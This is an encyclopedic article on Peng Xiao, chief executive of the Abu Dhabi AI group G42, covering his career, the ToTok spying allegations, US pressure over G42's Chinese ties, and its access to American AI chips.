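# Peng Xiao, chief executive of G42: his career and public statements

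## Peng Xiao's career and the press reports about it

Peng Xiao is the group chief executive of G42, or Group 42 Holding, an artificial intelligence and cloud-computing group in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president, founded the group in 2018, according to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business. He is also its chairman and controlling shareholder, Gordon reported in Fortune in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (2023). Mubadala, an Emirati sovereign wealth fund, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, have invested in G42. The New York Times reported in *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant’s Ties to China* (2023) that G42's businesses included an Arabic-language AI model, a health-care company, a genome-sequencing programme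 and a subsidiary that sells surveillance technology to police forces.

Xiao matters to AI governance because American companies and officials have to decide how far to trust the group he runs. OpenAI agreed in October 2023 to let G42 deploy its models in the Emirates, and Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion stake in April 2024. G42 also wants advanced American chips, which some foreign buyers need a licence to buy under US export controls. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the country as a test case for American dealings with states that want good relations with both the United States and China. Xiao also sits on Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which develops and carries out the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to *Peng Xiao*, a biography on the website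 of MBZUAI, the city's AI university.

### From MicroStrategy to Pegasus

Most of what the public knows about Xiao's early career comes from Xiao. On LinkedIn he gives 1994 for a bachelor's degree from Hawaii Pacific University and 1997 for a master's degree from George Washington University, as Asia Times reported. The New York Times found nothing about his years before college, either there or in his corporate profiles, and remarked that so thin a record is rare for the head of a prominent company. (Some outlets write his name in the Chinese order, as Xiao Peng.)

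He then worked for MicroStrategy, a business-software company in Virginia, from 1999 to 2014, according to his LinkedIn profile. His official biographies are vaguer. Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's *Peng Xiao* says he spent "a decade" in the industry, ending as senior executive vice president, chief technology officer and chief information officer. The difference may just be loose wording. SALT's *Peng Xiao*, an older biography on an investment conference's website, adds that he managed more than 1,000 engineers and led research and development for all the company's products.

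MicroStrategy's *Proxy Statement* (2015), a securities filing sent to shareholders before the company's annual meeting, supports the outline. Its share-ownership table lists Xiao, with 60 shares, among the executives whose holdings the company had to disclose. He is missing from the list of executive officers as of 20 March 2015, which names Timothy Lang as chief technology officer. That fits a departure in 2014 or very early in 2015.

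In 2015 Xiao became chief executive of Pegasus, a data-analysis company in the UAE. The company is unrelated to the Pegasus phone spyware made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. It sold a platform, intended for city governments and public-safety agencies, that collected and processed data from many kinds of source and analysed it using machine learning. Pegasus claimed that the platform could handle billions of data points a day and produce results in near real time.

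Pegasus called itself "a DarkMatter company" in a press release of 29 April 2017, so the tie to DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity and surveillance company, does not depend on anonymous officials. The release, published by Zawya (2017), a Middle Eastern business news site, announced a memorandum of understanding with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The two firms signed it at Huawei's "safe city" conference in Dubai. They planned to combine Pegasus's analytics with Huawei's Public Safety Cloud and sell the result to cities. Xiao called the agreement "a significant step forward" in his company's plans to go to market. *Inside U.S. Efforts* describes it as a deal to develop surveillance technologies for police forces. That description is fair, since Huawei's representative spoke in the release of a "Policing Big Data Cloud". But a memorandum of understanding records only an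 intention, and the announcement gave no customer, price or delivery date. The firms also signed it before the US imposed sanctions on Huawei.

Using company records from the data platform WireScreen, The Wire China found that Pegasus had already opened a Chinese subsidiary, Pegasus Technology Beijing, in 2015, with Xiao as executive director. The magazine could not establish what the subsidiary did, but found that its supervisor is also the general manager of one of G42's Beijing companies. The same records list Xiao as vice-chairman of Guangzhou HeyGears Technology, a 3D-printing firm in which G42 invested in 2019.

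DarkMatter itself faces a much more serious allegation. According to The Wire China, Reuters reported that the company hired former American intelligence officials to develop a system later used to spy on opponents of the Emirati government. That operation hacked people, whereas Pegasus advertised software for customers who already had data or could collect it. The two had the same corporate parent, so it is reasonable to ask what Xiao, as head of one subsidiary, knew about the rest of the group. The Wire China, *Inside U.S. Efforts* and Gambrell's (2020) Associated Press report, *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok*, all connect him with DarkMatter through his job at Pegasus, but none reports that he was involved in the hacking.

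G42 told Gambrell in January 2020 that it "has no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever," and did not answer further questions. Yet its website then listed as a subsidiary Pax AI, which Gambrell identified from job postings as the new name of Pegasus, and other former DarkMatter and Pegasus employees had moved to G42. The denial could still be true if Pegasus had left DarkMatter by then, but it leaves out a good deal about where part of G42 came from.

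Xiao has led G42 since its founding in 2018. He was still its group chief executive in October 2026, when he spoke at the Dubai AI Festival, as Abigael reported in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). He also sits on the Abu Dhabi council and chairs the hospital Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, an appointment G42 announced in *Peng Xiao Appointed Chairman of Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi*. He was one of the first trustees of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI).

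### ToTok

The first international controversy to involve G42 concerned ToTok, a phone app (unrelated to TikTok) that offered free messages, voice calls and video calls. The UAE had long banned internet calling, so Skype and WhatsApp calls did not work there and iPhones came without FaceTime. Nearly everyone in the country comes from somewhere else, so a working way to call home was very useful. The telecommunications regulator quickly approved ToTok, state-linked media promoted it, and millions of people downloaded it within months.

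On 22 December 2019 The New York Times, citing US officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment, reported that ToTok was a spying tool of the Emirati government. According to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019), which relayed the report, the government used the app to follow "every conversation, movement, relationship, appointment, sound and image" of its users. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, with Google citing only a "policy issue". An American diplomat told Gambrell that embassy and consular staff in the UAE had orders to delete it from government devices.

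The alleged spying required no hacking, because users gave the app access to their microphone, pictures and location when they installed it, as they would for many other apps. Bill Marczak, a computer scientist who studies Emirati surveillance, said that people were in effect installing the spyware themselves. Patrick Wardle, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, took the app apart and found that it "simply does what it claims to do". ToTok's co-founder Giacomo Ziani quoted this in his defence. Gambrell pointed out that in the next sentence Wardle had called this the genius of the operation, if it was one. Inspecting the app therefore could not settle whether it was used for spying. That would take evidence from the servers showing who held the data and who could read it.

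According to the 2019 American assessment, the harvested data was held by Pax AI, "which Mr. Xiao ran", as The New York Times put it in *Inside U.S. Efforts*. His LinkedIn page says he left Pegasus in 2018, before ToTok's launch, so he may not have been in day-to-day charge of Pax AI when the data arrived. This matters less because Pax AI was by then one of G42's companies and Xiao was the head of G42. The published accounts contain nothing on whether he knew of a transfer to Emirati intelligence or ordered one. Marczak was describing capability when he told The New York Times that ToTok's encryption did not stop G42 from reading conversations and that the app "could have fed" data to the intelligence services.

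The app's makers denied all the allegations. In a video quoted by the technology site Input, Ziani said, "We are not linked to any government," and asked Apple and Google to restore the app. The developers said in a written statement that security and privacy had been their priority "since day one", according to NDTV. Emirati authorities said that they prohibit unlawful interception. Ziani also told Gambrell that he knew nothing about the security background of the people and companies around the project, and suggested, without evidence, that professional jealousy and the US-China trade dispute were behind the criticism.

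Company records contradict part of this defence. They listed G42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder, and G42 confirmed to Gambrell that it was the registered shareholder, though Ziani spoke of another substantial investor whom he would not name. Marczak used market filings to identify the sole director of ToTok Technology as an executive at Sheikh Tahnoon's Royal Group. He also identified the sole director of Breej Holding, the developer named in Apple's store, as the sheikh's adopted son. These owners and directors linked the app to the family of the national security adviser, regardless of what its co-founder knew. The links do not prove that anyone used the app to spy, a claim that still rests on an assessment only officials have seen.

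### The New York Times on Xiao, November 2023

Nearly four years later, on 27 November 2023, the same newspaper published *Inside U.S. Efforts*, an article mainly about American fears that G42 was passing technology to Chinese companies. In the most specific intelligence claim about Xiao, US officials said that the CIA had produced a classified profile of him, but the newspaper added that the profile's conclusions "are unclear". The article also reported that US agencies had begun to look more closely at Xiao and G42 around 2020, when Washington was offering the UAE its F-35 fighter jets and wanted to keep related technology from adversaries, and that the Biden administration had raised concerns about G42's leadership with the Emiratis.

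The CIA may have profiled Xiao because it suspected him of something, or because he runs a company that a foreign security chief controls. Readers cannot tell which from the article, so the profile alone does not establish wrongdoing. Some later accounts went further than the original report. Asia Times, for example, wrote that the agency had "opened a file to investigate Xiao". Bloomberg did its own reporting in 2024. OODA Loop's *Caught Between the US and China, a Powerful AI Upstart Chooses Sides*, a digest of that reporting, says Bloomberg's sources described US intelligence officials as fixated on Xiao. This makes the reported interest in him more credible but does not show what the officials concluded.

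The article included some praise for Xiao. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras, a Californian chip company that was building a supercomputer with G42, called Xiao "a visionary" and said that no American official had raised concerns with him. Feldman had a large contract with G42, which gave him a commercial interest in praising Xiao. G42 declined an interview with Xiao, but Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, said the company's operations "remain in full compliance" with US regulations.

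### Xiao's answer at the Fortune Global Forum

Two days after publication, at a Fortune magazine conference in Abu Dhabi, the magazine's executive editor, Matt Heimer, asked Xiao on stage about the article. Xiao said that he had seen it but had not "finished reading" it. Gordon quotes him as saying, "Someone sent it to me, and something more important happened." Xiao said he had got the gist and agreed that everyone needs to pay attention to how AI develops and what people use it for.

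Xiao confirmed that he had given up his American nationality for an Emirati one. He explained that he had come to the country almost nine years earlier in answer to "a call to action from this nation", and that since he was doing important work there he was "very happy to join the citizenship of the UAE". This timing is consistent with a move from MicroStrategy to Pegasus around the beginning of 2015, but it doesn't show when he changed nationality or whether anyone asked him to.

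Peng Xiao said G42 makes sure that no sensitive information leaks from its data-centre link in the United States, and that if American partners share data with it, "we are accountable for ensuring that data is kept safe and sound here". The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations* includes an example from the same session: when G42 sends its Arabic data to California for training on Cerebras's machines, "there is no data leakage". He spoke of frameworks for privacy and for classifying data, and considered the safety of G42's AI systems "fairly well addressed". The Circuit noted that he did not go into specifics. The California example is an odd choice, because the American worry was about technology and data leaving American hands and reaching China.

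But Xiao said that once data or models reach clients, "you don't have that type of control anymore". The Circuit's version also quotes him as saying, "How they use it, you as a vendor cannot be held accountable." The first remark describes a technical and commercial fact, and most software suppliers would agree with it. The second is a contestable claim about responsibility, because a vendor chooses its customers, writes the contract and, if it runs the service on its own machines, can keep watching and cut a customer off. The difference between losing control and losing accountability matters a great deal for G42, whose subsidiaries sell to police forces and which wants American chips on the promise that they will not serve the wrong users.

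Neither Gordon nor The Circuit records him saying anything about the CIA profile, Pegasus, DarkMatter or ToTok.

### Four grades of evidence

Some claims about Xiao are easier for an outsider to check than others. The legislators' claims come last in the table below because their main charge is the broadest. In a January 2024 letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that G42 works extensively with China's "military, intelligence services and state-owned entities", according to The New York Times' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Consider Trade Limits With A.I. Company*.

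| Grade | Claims | What Xiao or his companies have said |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by Xiao | He gave up US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. He led Pegasus when it signed with Huawei. | He gave his reasons for the first at the Fortune forum, and praised the Huawei agreement in 2017. |
| Shown in company records | He was a senior executive of MicroStrategy and is executive director of Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary. G42 was ToTok's sole registered shareholder. | G42 confirmed that it was a registered shareholder of ToTok. |
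| Reported from unnamed officials | The CIA wrote a profile of him. ToTok was an Emirati spying tool, and Pax AI stored its data. | ToTok's makers denied the spying. Xiao did not address the profile in the published accounts of the forum. |
| Alleged by legislators | G42 works extensively with China's military and intelligence services. | G42 had said in November 2023, before the letter, that it complied fully with US regulations. |

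## Dropping Chinese suppliers and investments to work with American companies

In 2023 G42 had agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI, but it also had ties to Chinese companies. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reports that G42 used Huawei servers in its data centres, owned $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, and worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI. American officials wanted G42 to give up these ties, and by December Xiao was telling reporters that it would.

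### What American officials feared

One fear was that if American chips and AI models ran in data centres full of Huawei equipment, someone in China might find a way to access them. US officials allege that Huawei has ties to China's military and that its devices expose customers to Chinese espionage, which Huawei has long denied (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*).

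American technology could also reach China without spying. G42 might pass it to a Chinese partner, or rent that partner computing time on chips that stay in Abu Dhabi. Renting is harder to police than smuggling because customs officers have nothing to inspect.

The worry about genetic data began during the pandemic, when G42 agreed with BGI to build one of the world's largest Covid testing centres. Critics accused BGI's parent group of trying to collect Americans' genetic data through tests donated to the state of Nevada. According to Confino, American officials warned that G42 might have given China a way to get such data. Confino reports no case in which data from those tests reached China.

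### Export controls and the Entity List

Washington had no authority over G42, but it could restrict the American companies that G42 wanted to buy from. The Commerce Department can refuse, delay or attach conditions to an export licence for advanced AI chips. It can also put a foreign organisation on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled American goods. It listed several BGI subsidiaries in March 2023, saying their genetic data could help the Chinese government with surveillance. Being listed would have been disastrous for G42, which planned to build its business on Nvidia's chips.

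American officials used this leverage in private for months before Xiao said anything in public. The director of the CIA and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, were among those who led talks in Washington and Abu Dhabi, and officials raised the possibility of sanctions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account in July 2026, which the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva summarized in *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American technology*. According to that summary, a senior Commerce official, Alan Estevez, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi in the spring of 2023 that the Emirates had to choose between American and Chinese technology. When the sheikh visited the United States in June, the Americans gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese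 partners, and he agreed to them. The summary gets some dates wrong, such as G42's founding, which it puts in 2019, a year late, so the months given here may also be wrong.

If the chronology is right, G42's chairman had accepted the American terms about half a year before Xiao presented the choice to the press.

### The Financial Times interview, December 2023

In a Financial Times interview published on 7 December 2023, Xiao said that G42, as a commercial company, had to choose. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. G42 would phase out its purchases of Huawei hardware and use American suppliers.

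Xiao gave a business reason. He said the American government and American partners had given G42 the impression that it needed to be very cautious, and that to deepen a relationship "which we cherish", it "simply cannot do much more" with its earlier Chinese partners. Al-Monitor, a news site on the Middle East, summarised his aim as keeping access to American-made chips. Xiao did not concede that the Chinese equipment had been unsafe. His wording also left open whether G42 would continue some work with those partners or keep running the servers it already had.

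Xiao also denied that G42 had deep AI research relationships with Chinese companies, according to The Blaze, a conservative American outlet that quoted the interview. But Confino reports that AI research made up a notable portion of G42's work with Chinese companies. Whether the two accounts conflict depends largely on what counts as "deep". Xiao added that the Chinese were "not leaders in this domain", so G42 would lose little by leaving them.

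Fortune reported that G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi had told The New York Times in November that the company was already working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware".

### Representative Gallagher's letter

The interview did not satisfy Congress. On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, wrote to Raimondo about G42. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), which he chaired, released the letter the following week. It contains the broadest public accusation an American official has made against Xiao. Gallagher alleged that Xiao "operates and is affiliated with an expansive network" of Emirati and Chinese companies. He wrote that these companies develop technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "materially support" human rights abuses and China's policy of putting civilian technology to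 military use.

For this charge Gallagher cited "documents reviewed by the Committee", which he did not attach or describe. Most of the evidence that an outsider can check comes from the press. He relied on The Wire China for Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary, and his footnotes cite news reports on G42, BGI and a Chinese scientist, along with one think-tank paper. He overstated his case at least once, writing that the State Department had "taken action against DarkMatter" when the action he described was fines on the company's former American employees. He also called DarkMatter a corporate affiliate of G42, a connection that G42 had denied in 2020.

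Gallagher wrote that Microsoft and Dell sold export-controlled products and had extensive dealings with G42, so their hardware and software could end up with G42's Chinese affiliates. He argued that Huawei could get around American controls by using advanced hardware or cloud computing through a partner like G42, and that G42's analytical capacity could help BGI exploit the genetic data it already held.

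Gallagher was also suspicious of academic ties. In June 2023 G42 had signed a research agreement with Petuum, an American AI company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University and early investment from the Chinese technology group Tencent. Petuum's founder, Eric Xing, and Xiao both had positions at MBZUAI, which works with Chinese universities that are subject to American export controls. Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Xiao and G42 were using these connections for "illicit technology transfer". He made a similar request about joint research between a G42 subsidiary and Song-Chun Zhu, a former UCLA researcher who founded an AI institute in Beijing with the Chinese science ministry. The connections may justify an inquiry, but Gallagher offered no example of a transfer.

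He asked Commerce to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. The case for including them varies a good deal from one company to the next:

| Companies that Gallagher named | Reported link to G42 or Xiao |
|---|---|
| Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence; Presight AI | Both are G42 subsidiaries. |
| G42 Shanghai Investment | It carries G42's name. Gallagher gave no details. |
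| Pegasus Technology (Beijing) | Xiao is its executive director, according to The Wire China. |
| Guangzhou Heygears Technology | G42 invested in it, and Xiao is vice-chairman, according to The Wire China. |
| Beijing Yeecall Interactive Network Technology | ToTok used its technology, according to ToTok executives whom The Wire China cites. |
| Hayat BioTech; Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology | Gallagher did not explain why he included them. |
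| Five companies with DarkMatter in their names, in Guangzhou, Hong Kong, Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu | Gallagher cited no ownership record that ties them to the Emirati DarkMatter. |

The last row accounts for more than a third of the list. A shared name is weak evidence of shared ownership, so anyone relying on the letter would need to check the company registers first.

G42 responded on 11 January, denying connections to the Chinese government and its "military industrial complex" and calling a worldwide network of partnerships "standard practice among global technology companies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*. That is a fair reply to the complaint that G42 had Chinese partners at all, but it does not address what particular companies on the list did.

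Gallagher wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February for any company Commerce decided not to list. There is no known public reply. Nasha Niva reports that Washington had discussed listing G42 but chose to try persuasion first. In November 2025, Commerce approved chip sales to the group. This does not settle whether Gallagher was right about the network, since officials could have believed much of what he wrote and still thought they would get more from G42 by bargaining.

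### "Already divested", February 2024

G42 went further in February, when its $10 billion technology fund, 42XFund, said it had sold all its holdings in China, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. On 10 February Gallagher said he was glad to see G42 "reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies".

Two days later Xiao confirmed it in an interview for Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). "All of our China investments that were previously made are already divested," he said, adding that G42 therefore no longer needed any physical presence in the country. The company would instead invest in the United States and other Western markets, including Israel, Germany and Britain. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai that month, Xiao said that the break "was not easy" and that G42 had accepted constraints.

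G42 told Bloomberg that it had followed a strategy "since 2022" of aligning with American partners and not engaging with Chinese companies. But in 2022 it launched 42XFund with headquarters in Shanghai and put a former head of strategic investments at JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, in charge of the office there, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. The fund is hard to reconcile with the strategy unless the strategy came later that year, and Xiao was still describing the end of Huawei purchases as a new choice in December 2023.

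### Microsoft's investment and the White House's reasons

As conditions of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies accepted a binding security framework they had developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. Microsoft also needed American export licences for a second phase of the agreement, in which it would send large-scale AI components to the Emirates.

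The New York Times described Microsoft's deal with G42 as "largely orchestrated" by the Biden administration, according to Nover's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*. Officials held back Microsoft's investment until G42 had made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei equipment from its networks, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favours tight controls.

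Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event in June 2024 that the United States wants "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where it has a strong military or economic presence. He called the partnership a "positive development" because Microsoft offered an alternative to Huawei. Supporters also argued that denying the Emirates American technology would push the country towards China. The argument has some force, but it gave G42 an advantage in the bargaining, because the threat that the company would return to Chinese suppliers was part of the reason to court it.

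At a June 2024 meeting at Sheikh Tahnoon's estate in McLean, Virginia, Xiao gave American officials a presentation on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. He warned that without cooperation with G42, China's progress could soon endanger the American lead, according to Nasha Niva's summary of the Journal's reporting. The officials argued openly about whether to believe him. Seven months later, DeepSeek's release shocked Silicon Valley. Xiao's warning about the company proved more accurate than his statement in December that Chinese firms were not leaders in AI, but this does not show that working with G42 was the remedy.

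### Whether the Huawei equipment went

Xiao's statements and the terms of the Microsoft deal contained separate promises about hardware, shareholdings and the transfer of technology. The evidence is best for hardware. The Journal reported that G42 got rid of $150 million worth of Huawei equipment, according to Nasha Niva. Drawing on the same investigation, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (2026) added in *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* that G42 replaced a batch of Chinese equipment with machines from the American company Cisco. The newspaper accepts that the replacement happened, even though it has good reason to dislike the story.

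In 2023 the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover to find out whether Washington could trust G42. Gannon met Xiao many times, and Xiao assured him that Americans could have access to the company's data centres and employees. Nasha Niva reported that when American intelligence found facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared.

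Global Times was more favorable to G42, concluding that American intelligence had found nothing beyond normal business between the company and China. Both accounts could be true, since a purchase or partnership can be ordinary business and still break a promise to stop such dealings. Neither account specifies which promises the intelligence contradicted or includes a response from Xiao. They also omit the total value of G42's Huawei equipment, so $150 million could be nearly all of it or only part.

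### Where the China fund went

On 8 July 2024, five months after Xiao said the Chinese investments were gone, Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund. The report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, described the fund as still holding stakes in units of Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance and JD.com.

Lunate and G42 both belong to Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire. According to Bloomberg, Lunate is a unit of International Holding Company, a listed conglomerate that the sheikh chairs. His private firm, Royal Group, owns most of that conglomerate and is G42's parent company. The Circuit's *Lunate’s $105 billion in assets make it an overnight MENA powerhouse* also traces Lunate's ownership to Royal Group, but through a different company, Chimera.

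Whether this counts as divestment depends on what the sale was meant to achieve. If Washington wanted the company that would hold American chips to stop managing Chinese investments, the transfer to Lunate goes some way towards that, and Xiao's statement about "our" investments could be accurate for G42. The transfer did very little to get Emirati money out of Chinese technology, and nothing by Gallagher's standard, under which any investment in China funds the Communist Party's military build-up. It also left the same man in control of both the American partnership and the Chinese stakes. That seems the more serious problem, because the fear had always been about influence over G42.

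Bloomberg found it unclear what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets, so nobody outside the negotiations can say whether the company broke its promise. A G42 spokesman referred questions to 42XFund, which did not respond, and Lunate declined to comment. Pentagon officials already doubted that G42 would cut itself off from China entirely. *American National Security for Sale*, a later report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, treated the transfer as an apparent attempt to obscure G42's Chinese ties. That goes further than Bloomberg's reporting, which raised questions about the spirit of the agreement but did not establish a motive.

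### The missile report

On 25 October 2025, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had obtained information in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two sources told the newspaper that the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American officials believed that the improvement would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

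G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025). FDD wants Washington to consider suspending technology transfers to the Emirates, but it calls G42's involvement unconfirmed.

Officials who had seen the intelligence debated whether G42 knew that the technology would help the Chinese military, and the Emirates may not have broken any law. Flight software can have civilian uses, and Huawei is a telecommunications company, so G42 could have sold or shared something without knowing where it would end up. The Senate Banking Democrats call the technology American, which would suggest a possible breach of US export controls, but Middle East Eye and The Week describe it only as technology that G42 provided. Neither account mentions any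 involvement by Xiao, who was chief executive at the time.

American agencies learned of the alleged transfer in 2022. The accounts do not date the transfer, but it must have happened before Sheikh Tahnoon accepted the American demands in June 2023 and before Xiao's public statements that December. So even if the intelligence is correct, it is not evidence that G42 broke those later commitments, though it helps explain why American officials pressed so hard for them. Raimondo reportedly told senior Emirati officials that the policy was "one strike and you're out".

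The press accounts describe no further transfer of technology to China since 2023. The independent audit that the Americans demanded might have provided better evidence than the lack of such reports, but neither Nasha Niva nor The Jerusalem Post reports its results.

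## American chips, World Liberty Financial and the plan to export computing

G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers to get American chips, and between May 2025 and July 2026 Washington made it steadily easier for the company to buy them. According to the Reuters article *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE government agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In return, the US government gave the UAE access to Nvidia's chips.

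### From a preliminary agreement to licence-free chips

On 15 May 2025, while President Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the U.S. and UAE governments unveiled a plan for an AI campus there with five gigawatts of capacity. G42 would build the campus and run it with American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the computing was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, so G42 would be building mainly for other firms.

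The announcement didn't specify the number of chips, but the Senate Banking Democrats summarise press reports of a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates would import about 500,000 advanced chips a year and G42 would get a fifth of them, or 100,000. These terms were under negotiation. In a June 2025 headline cited by the Democrats, Reuters described the campus deal as "far from finalised".

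Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, is a one-gigawatt cluster whose cost Reuters puts at $30 billion. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. According to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, Nvidia supplies the GB300 systems, Cisco provides the network security, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

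The first licence for G42 itself came in November 2025. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, were receiving approvals to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300 chips. This was a limit on purchases and not a record of deliveries, although the Senate Democrats describe it as an export of 35,000 chips. Even the full number would be about a third of G42's reported share for one year. Both companies had to meet security and reporting conditions, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor. G42 (2025) called the decision "a pivotal transition from planning to deployment".

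On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department went much further, moving the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category with more exceptions from licensing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence, and so can American companies with operations in the Emirates, including Amazon and xAI. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the department cited the UAE's trade with and investment in the United States, and said that the country had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February.

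The approval is limited if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 10, 2027", according to the rule as quoted in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), by the American law firm Skadden. *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the date as 6 April and says that the two companies must have their headquarters in the United States by then or apply again. The two dates probably have different starting points: 6 April is 270 days after Commerce posted the rule on 10 July, and 10 April is 270 days after its official publication on 14 July.

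The condition is an odd one for a group whose chairman is another country's national security adviser. An American headquarters would put more of G42 within reach of American courts and regulators, but Sheikh Tahnoon could still control it. The deadline also gives Commerce some leverage, which it needs more now that it no longer approves G42's purchases one licence at a time. In its statement of 17 July, G42 welcomed the rule as "an important milestone" but did not mention the condition or any plan to meet it.

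### Building through the Iran war

Soon after the war began, Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region were still not back to normal in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted.

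Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates were quietly revising it. They said the first phase would go ahead with extra protection from air attack. The remaining four gigawatts would probably be spread across several sites around the country, some underground, instead of a single campus, and officials were considering mountain sites for military and other sensitive data. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were "subject to continuous review". Its statement is consistent with the report, since the first phase could stay on schedule while the government revises the rest.

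Construction seems to have continued. People familiar with the matter told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) that state-backed companies took steps to protect workers at the height of the war and carried on. In June, TradeArabia still expected the first phase to be running before the end of the year (*Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). By late October, G42 had given no date more precise than 2026, according to *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026). None of these accounts gives the number of chips delivered or reports that the first 200 megawatts are in operation.

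Xiao is not known to have spoken publicly about the safety of Gulf data centres since the war began. His best-documented speech of the period, at the GITEX technology fair in December, covered power, network speeds and demand but not air attack. This is a gap in his sales pitch, because a foreign bank or ministry that relied on computers in Abu Dhabi would want to know what happens if a drone hits them.

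### The Assurance Compute Framework

In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop" the Assurance Compute Framework, a monitoring system to guard against the smuggling of its American chips and their use over the internet by unauthorized customers.

G42 promised to verify the location and physical control of every regulated chip to prevent smuggling. To guard against misuse over a network, it planned to track computing by the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes, and to protect those records cryptographically. The chips would sit in G42's Regulated Technology Environment, where it screens staff, restricts access, logs activity and separates regulated work from the rest. Together these measures would feed a "common operating picture" showing where the chips are and how they are being used.

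Location checks are easier than identifying customers. A token count can measure how much computing an account used, and good logs can identify the account, but neither can reveal who is behind a shell company that opened it. That requires conventional checks on customers and their owners. The framework depends on these checks, which the American and Emirati governments promised in May 2025 to improve.

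G42 would run the system and American officials would see its output. The announcement promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, but it names no outside auditor and gives American inspectors no way to check the machines without going through G42. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, still liked the idea and called it potentially "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. He said at a hearing that it "could allow American policymakers to have total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. By April the framework was on the agenda of an American-Emirati working group in Washington, according to *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens 'Ironclad' Partnership* (2026), an article on a site promoting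 the Emirates.

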